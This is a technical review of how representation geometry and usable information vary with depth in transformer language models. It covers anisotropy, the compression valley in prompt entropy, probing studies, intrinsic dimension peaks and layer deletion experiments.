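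The most recent theory in this tradition gives one score per model rather than a profile across depth, so it cannot settle whether the middle layers carry the most. In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) derive the score from Bayesian statistics and find that it predicts the quality of Pythia, Qwen3.5 and other models. With the best choice of its one free parameter, the score is a constant plus half the logarithm of the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the eigenvalues, so it is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Under certain assumptions, the final layer's weights are enough to compute it. Wilson and colleagues also find an optimal heaviness, so a heavier tail is not always better.

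Experiments that delete parts of the spectrum help to show that a weight matrix can carry important information even when a few directions dominate it. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that divided the singular values of transformer weights into ten equal bands and removed one band at a time. Removing the band with the largest values severely damaged both perplexity and reasoning. In the paper's own experiments, models were also more sensitive to losing a small set of strong directions than to matched controls. A key matrix with an effective rank of 10 may therefore be easy to compress because ten directions account for nearly all of its effect, and the model may depend heavily on those ten.

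## The view that middle layers carry the least, judged by their activations

Researchers who measure activations directly usually get a different result from D-Rank's. In many decoders, the token vectors spread across many directions near the input, concentrate in a few in the middle layers and spread out again towards the output. Supporters of this view interpret the concentration as compression, in which the middle layers discard detail and keep what generalizes. The evidence for the concentration is good, at least for the residual stream, but the evidence about what the model discards is much weaker.

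### Anisotropy peaks in the middle of decoders

Razzhigaev and colleagues reported the earliest of these results, the hump in anisotropy, in 2023. They removed code, media and HTML tags from enwik8, a 100-million-byte extract of English Wikipedia, and ran the remaining text through each model.

The hump appeared in GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, three versions of Llama-2 and two of Falcon-7B. The curves were level in the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

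Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the average vector before measuring, which makes their result more convincing. If a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular, their matrix-based entropy is log 100, or 4.61. If the same vector of length 10, perpendicular to all of them, is then added to every token, the entropy falls to 0.10, although the distance between any two tokens doesn't change. Subtracting the average removes the shared vector and raises the entropy to 4.60. The hump that Razzhigaev and colleagues found therefore can't come from an offset that all tokens share. It could still come from a few tokens with extreme vectors, because subtracting the average doesn't remove those.

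### The compression valley in prompt entropy

Skean and colleagues gave the dip its usual name, the compression valley. They measured prompt entropy on passages of at least 30 tokens from the WikiText-103 collection of Wikipedia articles, without subtracting the average vector.

They compared three models of different types. They published the curves as plots without a table of values, but describe the shapes as follows:

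| Model | Type | Prompt entropy from first layer to last |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder | high throughout, with mild changes |
| Pythia-410M | decoder | strong dip in the middle |
| Mamba 370M | state-space model, which reads left to right and carries a running summary instead of using attention | flatter than Pythia, lower than BERT |

It is unclear whether Mamba's curves are flat. The main text calls them flat, but the caption of the same plot groups Mamba with Pythia as a model with pronounced changes. An earlier version of the study, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), also described Mamba as more stable than Pythia.

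Skean and colleagues prefer the explanation that autoregressive training (learning to predict the next item from the previous ones) causes the valley. They report a valley in AIM, an image model that predicts the next patch of a picture, but not in four image models trained in other ways. Mamba also learns by predicting the next token, so if its curve is flat, autoregressive training isn't enough to produce a valley, and causal attention may be necessary too.

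*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the type of attention matters. It reports the usual dip in prompt entropy in decoders such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, but roughly constant entropy in KaLM, which uses full, encoder-style attention. KaLM is an embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector for search or comparison, and its developers built it from Gemma 3. Gemma 3 and KaLM are therefore a closer comparison than Pythia and BERT, though KaLM has also had further training for its new purpose.

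The valley in prompt entropy doesn't show that middle layers mix up different texts. Skean and colleagues offer a theorem linking prompt entropy to dataset entropy, the spread of the passage averages. It implies that dataset entropy is larger when every prompt has the highest possible prompt entropy than when every prompt has the lowest. However, the proof omits the division by the sum of the eigenvalues, which their own definition requires. With that step restored, both cases reduce to a set of passage vectors of equal length pointing in random directions, and the dataset entropy is the same.

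### How deep the valley is, and whether it has two sides

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the measurement on 7,500 school mathematics problems with six decoders, including Pythia at two sizes, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-7B. Entropy fell below 0.5 bits in the middle layers, and in Llama-3-8B it fell to 0.02. They label the plotted quantity "normalized entropy" but give it in bits, so the scale is ambiguous. The squared effective rank at the lowest value is 1.01 if 0.02 is in bits, or 1.10 for a prompt of 100 tokens if it is a fraction of the maximum. Either way, the vectors of a whole prompt lie almost entirely along one line.

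They place the low stretch at roughly 20% to 85% of the model's depth. In some models, though, the phase before it lasts only one layer. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports that entropy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is high at the first layer, drops sharply, and then rises to a peak around layer 27 of 32. A curve like this is a dip only if a single layer counts as its left side. Entropy in Qwen3-4B also goes from high to low to high, with its peak at layer 28 of 36.

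The most useful check on the overall shape comes from Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*. They pooled the token vectors from 100 prompts, subtracted the average and computed the squared version of effective rank. They also computed the participation ratio, another estimate of how many directions the vectors use. With $\lambda_i$ for the variance along the $i$-th direction, and before they rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, it is

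$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

In all eight decoders tested, both measures were lowest in the middle layers and rose in the final ones. Only the five Qwen models also had high values in the early layers, which made the profile a full U shape. In the two LLaMA models and Mistral-7B, the values started near their lowest and stayed there until the final layers.

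Two other studies contradict even that. *ShiftRAG* (2026) reports effective rank for Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Effective rank falls with depth or stays low in the deeper layers, and the decline is clearest in the late layers, where Chakraborty and colleagues found a recovery. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) covers eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 16 million tokens. The effective rank of their hidden states rises through the first of three phases, peaks near its end and then varies little.

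All three studies include Qwen2.5 models, so differences between model families can't fully explain why their results differ. The text, the pooling method and the exact formula probably all contribute. The evidence for a dip is strongest in the tokens of a single prompt, where several groups have found it independently. It is weaker in large pools of tokens from many texts, where the anisotropy results support a dip but the 16-million-token measurement doesn't.

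### The opposite shape inside the feed-forward step

It also matters where in the layer one measures. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, recorded activations from the feed-forward networks of three models instead of the residual stream. They factored these activations into a set of "concept" directions and then measured the geometry of the result. The table gives their figures for the last group of training checkpoints:

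| Model | Effective rank: first layer | Middle | Last | Intrinsic dimension: first layer | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroBERT-210M (encoder) | 196.9 | 7.2 | 119.3 | 67.5 | 34.1 | 45.5 |
| Pythia-410M (decoder) | 128.0 | 204.4 | 2.2 | 44.9 | 68.0 | 11.6 |
| SmolLM2-360M (decoder) | 87.6 | 213.8 | 1.9 | 43.7 | 63.8 | 15.3 |

Here the profile dips in the middle layers of the encoder and peaks in the middle layers of the decoders, the reverse of what Skean and colleagues found, even though both studies include Pythia-410M. The differences are large, and both measures show the same shape in every model, but three layers per model give only a rough profile.

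An experiment by Skean and colleagues helps to reconcile the two results. They measured entropy after each step inside a layer and found only mild compression in the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network before the model added them to the residual stream. Entropy dropped markedly after the addition. So the middle layers of a decoder may each produce varied outputs, while a few strong directions dominate the residual stream. On this reading, the valley is a property of the accumulated vectors that pass between layers, and is weak evidence of how much work each middle layer does.

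### How the concentration develops during training

The valley grows as the model learns, so the transformer's design alone doesn't explain it. Razzhigaev and colleagues tracked Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B through pretraining and found that anisotropy increased and then levelled off. In Pythia-410M, Skean and colleagues found that prompt entropy fell steadily in the middle layers over 143,000 training steps, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the valley first appeared at about step 1,000.

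Razzhigaev and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension, averaged over all layers, rose sharply early in training and then declined. Because of the averaging, this result doesn't show how intrinsic dimension varies with depth.

Bernas and colleagues propose a mechanism by which anisotropy grows. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products of error signals and input vectors, so directions in which the inputs vary a lot tend to receive larger updates. The layer then responds more strongly to those directions, so its outputs vary more along them, and they receive larger updates again. Bernas and colleagues argue that frequent words drive this loop, because their embeddings settle early and stay in a small region.

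The test of this idea used activations from early in training to find the few directions with the most variance. It then compared the gradient's energy per dimension along those directions with its energy per dimension along an equal number of other directions. In the middle layer of OLMo-1B, the ratio was 59 early in training and 22 late in training. Most of the ten models had a ratio above 1 early in training.

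The test would partly produce this result even without a feedback loop, because the gradient contains the input vectors as a factor and so would normally be larger along directions where the inputs vary more. Bernas and colleagues also report that the effect is usually strongest in early and middle layers. This could help explain why the middle layers are more anisotropic than the late ones, but not why they are more anisotropic than the early ones.

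### The information bottleneck interpretation

Skean and colleagues explain the valley with the information bottleneck, an idea that Naftali Tishby and others developed around 2000. Let $X$ be an input, $Y$ the thing to predict from it and $Z$ an internal representation of $X$. The best representation keeps as little as possible about the input and as much as possible about the target:

$$\min_{p(z \mid x)} \; I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

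The constant $\beta$ sets how many extra bits of information about the input are worth keeping to gain one more bit about the target. *What do your logits know?* (2026) recounts how Tishby and two co-authors applied this trade-off to deep learning in 2015 and 2017. They proposed that training includes a compression phase, in which layers progressively discard information that doesn't help predict the output.

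On this account, a decoder's middle layers discard detail and keep the features that generalize. BERT sees all the tokens at once, so it needs to discard less. Supporters also point out that vectors from intermediate layers often work better in search and classification than those from the last layer.

Researchers have measured the fall in prompt entropy and the scores of different layers on search and classification, but they have only inferred that the model lost detail, that the detail was irrelevant, and that losing it made the middle layers useful. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the bottleneck account as a hypothesis without causal evidence, and two of them also co-wrote the study that proposed it.

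Taken literally, the account conflicts with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that decoders almost surely lose no information about the prompt at any layer. Prompt entropy also rises again after the valley, so differences between tokens must remain for the later layers to amplify. *What do your logits know?* adds that residual connections tend to inhibit compression because they carry earlier vectors forward.

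This objection doesn't rule out a weaker version of the view, in which the middle layers keep every detail but make some of them so faint, relative to a few strong directions, that a simple classifier can't use them. Prompt entropy can't test this version because it is computed without the target $Y$.

The theory in Skean and colleagues' paper also fits the bottleneck account poorly. They argue that higher dataset entropy goes with more robust representations, and that too much compression within prompts can limit how well a layer separates them. If so, representations should be worse at the bottom of the valley, unless the compression there happens to stop at the right point.

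### Evidence that compression is useful

Skean and colleagues (2024) compared Llama3-8B with Mamba2-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In Llama3, lower entropy was associated with higher accuracy from the second layer onwards (correlation −0.43). Mamba2 showed neither compression nor this correlation. Skean and colleagues suggest that Llama3 scores higher (64% against 27%) because it compresses better.

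This comparison is weak evidence. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Mamba2 scored barely above that, so its accuracy had almost no room to vary with entropy. The two models also differ in many ways besides how much they compress, including their training data. Within Llama3, both entropy and accuracy change with depth, so they could be correlated without either affecting the other.

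Studies of training better support a link between compression and ability. In *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model first gains information about its outputs and then loses information about its inputs, as the bottleneck theory predicts. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds that lower effective dimensionality goes with higher accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, across Pythia and OLMo2 models. But these studies compare a model with itself at different points in training, and a model could compress its representations over that time without its middle layers being more compressed than its early ones.

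Researchers also disagree about whether low effective rank is good. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that most researchers have considered it harmful and have linked it to the declining performance of small Pythia models late in training. One study it describes reports nearly the opposite of the bottleneck account, associating low effective rank with memorizing short word sequences and high effective rank with generalization.

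### What a classifier can find in the valley

Rizwan and colleagues tested the weaker version most directly, by checking whether surface detail becomes harder to read in the valley while meaning becomes easier. To measure surface detail, they trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the input token from its vector. To measure meaning, they used MTEB, a large collection of tests for text embeddings.

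The first half of the prediction held. The probe identified tokens easily in the earliest layers and did worst around the middle. Its accuracy rose partway back in later layers, then fell again near the end. This fits the idea that the middle layers make exact wording harder to recover without erasing it.

The second half did not hold. Classification, retrieval and similarity scores improved from the early to the middle layers, fell or stalled at about 40% to 60% of the depth, and recovered later. Clustering scores generally improved with depth, and reranking scores stayed flat. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the model is "maximally compressed but not maximally meaningful" at these middle depths, and that the strongest representations appear after entropy begins to rise.

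They found a similar weak region in the full-attention model, whose entropy stayed roughly constant, so a weak region doesn't require falling entropy. Something else seems to change in the middle of these models, and prompt entropy doesn't always reflect it.

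## The view that usable information peaks at or after the middle

Other researchers judge a layer by how much information a simple method can extract from it. They train a small classifier on each layer's activations, or compare the activations of different texts directly, and measure how well this works for some task. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information but makes the message usable, an example that *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) takes from earlier work. On this view, the early and middle layers similarly make the meaning of a text easier to use, and the last layers then rearrange the result to predict the next token. Usable information should therefore rise and then fall with depth.

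Many experiments find that the last layer is not the best one to read from. The peak falls anywhere from the first quarter of the model to the second-to-last layer, depending on the property and the method. For some properties, usable information rises to a plateau and does not fall.

### Early measurements on small models

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained six-layer transformers of the same design on three objectives: predicting the next word, filling in hidden words (as BERT does) and translating. To estimate how much information a token's vector at each layer carries about the input token, they took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted the vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and computed the mutual information between the cluster and the token.

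In the next-word model, this information fell steadily with depth. In the translation model, it fell more gently. In the fill-in model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, so this direct measure of information did show a dip.

The data-processing inequality allows this recovery because it applies to a whole layer, not to one token's vector. Voita and colleagues suggest that the vector regains the information from other tokens in the context. The clustering may also contribute, because it ignores differences smaller than a cluster. A faint trace of the token's identity would therefore go undetected until a later layer amplified it. A check based on nearest neighbours gave almost the same curves, but it has the same weakness.

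In the same fill-in model, the vectors became more informative about the neighbouring words up to the second layer and less informative after that, so the profile across layers had a peak for this property and a dip for the other.

Work on grammar pointed to layers somewhat past the middle. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) describes a probe that rebuilds a sentence's grammatical tree from the distances between its word vectors. The probe worked best on layer 15 of the 24 in BERT-large, where it found 82.5% of the links between words. A related probe on layer 16 found the root of the tree in 90.1% of sentences.

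Probes of this kind can understate what deep layers add. If a deep layer has lost some information about word identity but gained information about context, a separate probe on each layer shows only the net effect. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a remedy that Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, which trains one probe on the input embeddings and another on the embeddings together with the deeper layer. The drop in prediction error between the two probes is the usable information the deeper layer adds. In ELMo and RoBERTa, two older language models, deeper layers added more than separate probes had suggested. Most of the studies below use separate probes, so some of the late declines they report may be smaller than they look.

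### Text embeddings from every layer

The best-known evidence for the hump comes from Skean and colleagues, who treated every layer of a model as a source of text embeddings. They used 32 English tasks from MTEB, the benchmark mentioned earlier:

| Type of task | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 10 | sorting bank customers' questions by topic |
| Sentence similarity | 9 | rating how close two sentences are in meaning |
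| Clustering | 6 | grouping scientific papers by field |
| Reranking | 4 | finding duplicates of a technical question |
| Pair classification | 3 | deciding whether two tweets are paraphrases |

The models were Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT and LLM2Vec. The LLM2Vec family includes versions of Llama 3 with attention in both directions. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

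Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores always produces a gain or a tie, so the smallest gains mean little. A 16% gain averaged over many tasks is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Skean and colleagues connect the result to the compression valley. But BERT's intermediate layers had the same advantage even though entropy stayed high throughout the model, so a layer can produce the best embeddings without any valley in entropy.

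In the newest large test, the best layer for language models was a little past the middle. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 linear probes on language and image models. Within each layer, they probed the output of eight steps, including both normalizations, attention, parts of the feed-forward network and both additions to the residual stream. For language models, the best fixed choice was the normalized vector that enters the feed-forward network at 60% of the model's depth. On average, it recovered 86% of the gain that the best combination of layer and step achieved over the residual stream after the last layer.

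Odonnat and colleagues made this choice using the same kind of evaluations, so it may do slightly worse on new tasks. They also found that choosing both the layer and the step gave a much larger gain than choosing the layer alone. Normalization only rescales the residual stream and cannot add information, so any advantage it gives a linear classifier must come from arranging the same content more conveniently.

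The peak comes much later with other methods of building sentence vectors. *ReverseEOL* (2026) uses prompts that ask a model to sum up a sentence in one word, and takes the vector from which the model would predict that word. In tests of sentence similarity with LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, the last layer always did poorly, but the second-to-last was generally the best or close to it. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) builds sentence vectors from attention values instead of the residual stream. Its best layers in LLaMA-2-7B were 20 to 27 of 32, and it used layers between 26 and 31 of 36 in Qwen3-8B.

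The late peak with one-word prompts makes sense because the next token to predict is a one-word summary of the sentence, so the layers that prepare the prediction also summarize the text. With ordinary averaging over tokens, the two tasks compete and the peak comes earlier.

### The generalization ridge

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, studied information about the correct next token rather than the meaning of the input. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as working out family relationships from a story. They report that layers somewhat above the middle hold the most of this information, with a gradual build-up before them and a drop after them. They call the peak the generalization ridge.

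Their estimate starts with the last token's vector at one layer for each of $N$ prompts, and the embedding of the correct next token for each prompt. They scale all of these to length 1. For each pair of prompts $i$ and $j$ they compute a similarity,

$$G_{ij} = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2\right),$$

and divide the resulting matrix by its trace, so that its eigenvalues sum to one. This gives one matrix, $G_Z$, for the layer and another, $G_Y$, for the answers. With $H$ for matrix-based entropy, the estimate is

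$$I(Z;Y) \approx H(G_Z) + H(G_Y) - H(G_{ZY}),$$

where $G_{ZY}$ is the entry-by-entry product of the two matrices, rescaled in the same way.

The clearest results come from an artificial arithmetic task. Each prompt is a sequence of numbers that goes up by a constant step and wraps around at some modulus, like hours on a clock, with random digits mixed in. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on sequences with modulus 13 and tested it both on that modulus and on others between 5 and 25. To measure accuracy at each layer, they stopped the model there and made it answer. The figures for the upper half of the model are:

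| Layer (of 12) | Estimated information | Accuracy, modulus 13 | Accuracy, other moduli | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.042 | 0.2% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% | 17.8% |
| 9 | 0.230 | 1.5% | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% | 55.2% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% | 65.9% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% | 71.6% |

Chang and colleagues read this as a trade-off between generalization and memorization. After layer 10, accuracy rises sharply on the modulus used in training and falls by seven points on the others, which supports the claim that the last layers specialize. "Memorization" may be too strong a word, since the model could have learned to apply modulus 13 everywhere.

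The information estimate is hard to believe at the last layer. It falls by more than 90% between layers 11 and 12, while overall accuracy peaks. If the 13 possible answers are equally common, a vector that gives the right one 93% of the time must carry at least 2.1 nats about it (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the estimate is 0.019 nats.

The likely reason is that the estimate depends on how far apart the vectors are. Suppose half the prompts have one answer and half have another, the two answers have perpendicular embeddings, and the layer gives each group of prompts its own vector. The layer's vector then identifies the answer perfectly, so the true mutual information is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 0.56 if the layer's two vectors are perpendicular, but 0.03 if their cosine is 0.99, even though a linear classifier could separate the groups without error in both cases. The estimate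 could therefore drop in late layers just because the final vectors all point in nearly the same direction. Chang and colleagues got the same trend with two other similarity functions, but those have the same weakness.

They also measured each layer's incremental gain by applying the formula to the change the layer makes, $Z_\ell - Z_{\ell-1}$, instead of to its full output. In GPT-2 Small, the gain was highest in the middle layers and small in the late ones. This measure doesn't subtract the information already present in the previous layer, so an update that repeats an existing signal can score as high as one that adds something new.

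Another of their experiments better supports late specialization. They froze a fine-tuned model and trained only one number per layer, which scaled that layer's contribution to the residual stream. In GPT-2, training these numbers on the unfamiliar moduli gave the final layers less weight than training them on modulus 13. Accuracy on unfamiliar moduli rose from 39% to 65%, and accuracy on modulus 13 fell from 100% to 72%.

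The location of the peak also depends on the target. Chang and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning on news summaries and estimated how much information each layer carries about the whole reference summary instead of the next token. This information peaked in the early to intermediate layers and then declined, at every stage of writing the summary.

### Answers that fade before the last layer

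A more direct test of a late decline is to check whether an answer read from an intermediate layer is better than the model's final answer. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, using questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text. They passed each layer's vector through the model's own output step, as if that layer were the last, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. This counts as usable information with a single fixed reader, so it needs no trained probe.

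In several model families, this information rose over a range of layers and then either levelled off or fell. In the Llama models it was generally higher at intermediate layers than at the end. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on CounterFact, a dataset of short factual statements, when the model answers from its last layer and from the best earlier one:

| Model | Questions | Last layer | Best earlier layer |
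|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | all | 54 | 71 |
| Llama2-7B | text differs from what the model learned in training | 43 | 66 |
| Llama2-7B | text agrees with what the model learned | 91 | 87 |
| Llama3.1-8B | all | 58 | 68 |
| Llama3.1-8B | text differs from what the model learned in training | 46 | 60 |
| Llama3.1-8B | text agrees with what the model learned | 90 | 86 |

These differences are large and don't depend on an entropy formula. An earlier layer gives better answers only when the text conflicts with what the model learned in training, or adds to it. When the two agree, the last layer is slightly better. So the last layers probably pull the prediction towards the learned fact, which reduces what the output step can read about the text. The same layers may be gaining another kind of information.

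### The peak in intrinsic dimension

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a peak in intrinsic dimension and argue that it marks the point where a model first represents what a text means. They studied five decoders with 32 layers each: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They used 20-token passages, 50,000 each from a collection of books, Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixed dataset. At each layer, they took the vector of each passage's last token as one data point.

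Their estimator extends the two-neighbour method described earlier. For several values of $k$, it compares the distances from a point to its $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours, and it uses a range of $k$ over which the estimate is stable. This makes the estimate less sensitive to noise at very small distances.

In four of the models, intrinsic dimension began to rise around layer 6 or 7 and mostly came back down by layer 20. In OPT the peak came later, roughly from layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another peak near the last layer, usually smaller, though in OLMo it was as high as the main one. Even at the main peak, the dimension was only in the tens, while each vector has 4,096 entries.

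A high intrinsic dimension doesn't by itself indicate abstraction, since random noise would also produce one. Cheng and colleagues make their case with several further results:

- When they shuffled the words of each corpus, the peak largely disappeared. Shuffled text is less predictable than real text, so the peak doesn't come from variety in the words alone. It seems to need text with structure.
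- Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia it grew during training.
- Passages that were close neighbours at the peak were usually not close neighbours at the input, so the model had regrouped them by something other than their initial vectors.
- The layers at the peak grouped passages in similar ways in different models.
- Probes for sentence length and for the presence of particular words did worse through the peak. Probes for scrambled word order, for out-of-place words and for clauses in the wrong order reached their best accuracy, or close to it, within the peak.

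Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model replaces surface detail with a fuller analysis of the passage, and that this analysis varies in more independent ways. Across 15 combinations of model and corpus, an earlier peak was also associated with better next-word prediction (rank correlation 0.65 between the layer where the peak starts and the prediction error). This is weak evidence because the 15 combinations include only five models.

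Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that all of these results are correlational. An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues, mostly of image and protein models, found that semantic information came together while intrinsic dimension was falling. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because Valeriani's group averaged over tokens and used a nearest-neighbour probe.

Probe accuracy on grammar and meaning rose to a maximum and then stayed fairly constant through the remaining layers, rather than forming a hump. Accuracy at detecting toxic comments and judging film reviews did the same. So the peak in intrinsic dimension seems to mark where this information first becomes easy to read, but the information doesn't become harder to read when intrinsic dimension falls.

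Other measurements also show a plateau. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B to predict how many more tokens the model would write when answering a school mathematics problem. The error fell mainly in the middle third of the layers and levelled off in the upper third. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compared which texts are neighbours at different layers of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8B. The last layers predicted the neighbours at other depths unusually well. The paper attributes this to these layers needing both the meaning extracted in the middle layers and concrete detail about tokens to predict the next word.

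### The objection that the middle is a weak point

The study of lexicality by Rizwan and colleagues is the most direct challenge to a peak in the middle. Several of its embedding scores fell or stalled at 40% to 60% of the depth, and the highest scores typically came in the last few layers, though not always the very last one.

They also ran a test that separates meaning from wording. Each example has an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but means something else. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. When they averaged the vectors over all tokens, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. When they used only the last token's vector, the rate stagnated or rose slowly over the same layers. Only the later layers separated the sentences more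 reliably. Failures remained common even near the output on SugarCrepe++, a harder set in which the distractor may change only a colour or swap subject and object.

Models with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) had similar success rates up to about the middle layer. After that, the tuned models improved faster. This suggests that much of the separation of meaning from wording happens in the second half of these models.

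Rizwan and colleagues and Skean and colleagues used the same benchmark, but they may disagree about the middle layers because they tested different models and a different mix of tasks. Rizwan and colleagues tested newer decoders and two models built for embedding. They found a weak middle in retrieval, which Skean and colleagues left out, but not in clustering or reranking, which make up 10 of Skean and colleagues' 32 tasks.

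The way of averaging could matter too. Rizwan and colleagues average over every token position to get the sentence vector. If this includes the BOS token, whose vector can be far longer than the rest in the middle layers, the averages for all texts would point in nearly the same direction there, and comparisons between them would be less informative. Odonnat and colleagues excluded such special tokens, and their best fixed depth, 60%, is at the edge of the region that Rizwan and colleagues found weak. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because last-token vectors also improved little in that region.

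The two groups agree that the last layer is often not the best. For current decoders, the evidence favours a peak somewhat after the middle over one at the exact centre.

### Two peaks in a 70-billion-parameter model

Some results fit neither a dip nor a hump. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) trained classifiers on the layers of two Llama models, using very short texts such as "A church and organ". The classifiers had to identify properties at three levels: features of a single object (such as whether an apple is edible), relations between two objects, and analogies among four.

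In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, more complex properties peaked later. Features of single objects were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, relations in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15. These peaks are all in or near the first half of the model, earlier than most peaks for sentence embeddings.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies each had two peaks, one around layers 12 to 16 and another around layers 25 to 33. The pattern appeared in all four experiments of this type, most clearly in what the attention and feed-forward steps add to the residual stream. Both peaks are in the first 42% of the model, so the dip between them is not the dip in the middle that other researchers report.

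Bogdan also added about 100 words of filler after the short text and trained the classifiers on the last filler word. Information about the original objects was then easiest to read around layer 35 in the large model, near the later of the two peaks. Bogdan suggests that large models may run two overlapping processes, one that analyses a phrase and another that combines it with the wider context.

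Bogdan attributes the double peak to scale, but the comparison can't establish this because it used only one large model, which was instruction-tuned, and one small model, which was a base model. The datasets were also small, with 60 word pairs in one experiment and 50 analogies in another. Even so, a study that sampled only a few of the 80 layers could easily miss one of the peaks, or mistake the dip between them for the middle of a U.

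## The view that early and late layers matter most, judged by removing or resizing them

The measurements so far come from observing a model without changing it, so they can't show whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Other researchers measure what the output depends on. They delete a layer, move it, or train a new model in which some layers are larger than others, and then record how the predictions change. In most of these experiments, the first layers matter a great deal and any single middle layer matters little. Results for the last layers vary with the method.

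Interventions also distinguish what a layer adds from what the vectors passing through it already contain. A probe after layer 20 reads everything the first 20 layers have added, while deleting layer 20 removes only that layer's addition. The vectors in the middle of a model could therefore hold the most usable information even if no single middle layer adds much of it.

### Deleting and swapping layers

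The residual stream makes deletion simple, because a model can skip a layer's two additions and pass the vectors on unchanged. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 decoders from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, without further training the models.

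Besides accuracy, they measured how far the altered model's predictions moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the intact model gives to $v$ as the next token and $q(v)$ is the altered model's probability. It is zero when the two sets of predictions agree exactly.

With a layer deleted or swapped with its neighbour, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. This range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model. Models damaged this way spread their predictions over many tokens instead of repeating a single one. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Deleting a middle layer did little harm and swapping two did even less, so the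 order of neighbouring middle layers seems to matter little.

An earlier experiment in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that deleting the first layer did serious damage, while deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. The paper cites a 2016 study of image networks with residual connections that also found the first layer exceptionally important. The evidence is therefore stronger for the early end of the U than for the late end.

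Deletion can understate what a layer does. If two layers write the same feature into the residual stream, deleting only one of them changes nothing. Later layers can also partly correct errors introduced by earlier ones, which researchers call self-repair. Lad and colleagues think such overlapping pathways explain much of the middle layers' robustness.

Deleting a layer can also overstate its role, because some of the harm comes from giving the remaining layers vectors unlike any in their training. The size of the layer's output may matter as well. In all 16 models, feed-forward outputs grew longer towards the end, so deleting a late layer removes a larger piece of the sum.

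### Why an indispensable layer may carry little information

Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector. They say the layer converts these vectors into the form the rest of the model uses. They also say its output depends only on the current token, which isn't strictly true because its attention step draws on earlier tokens, but the conversion could still be its main function.

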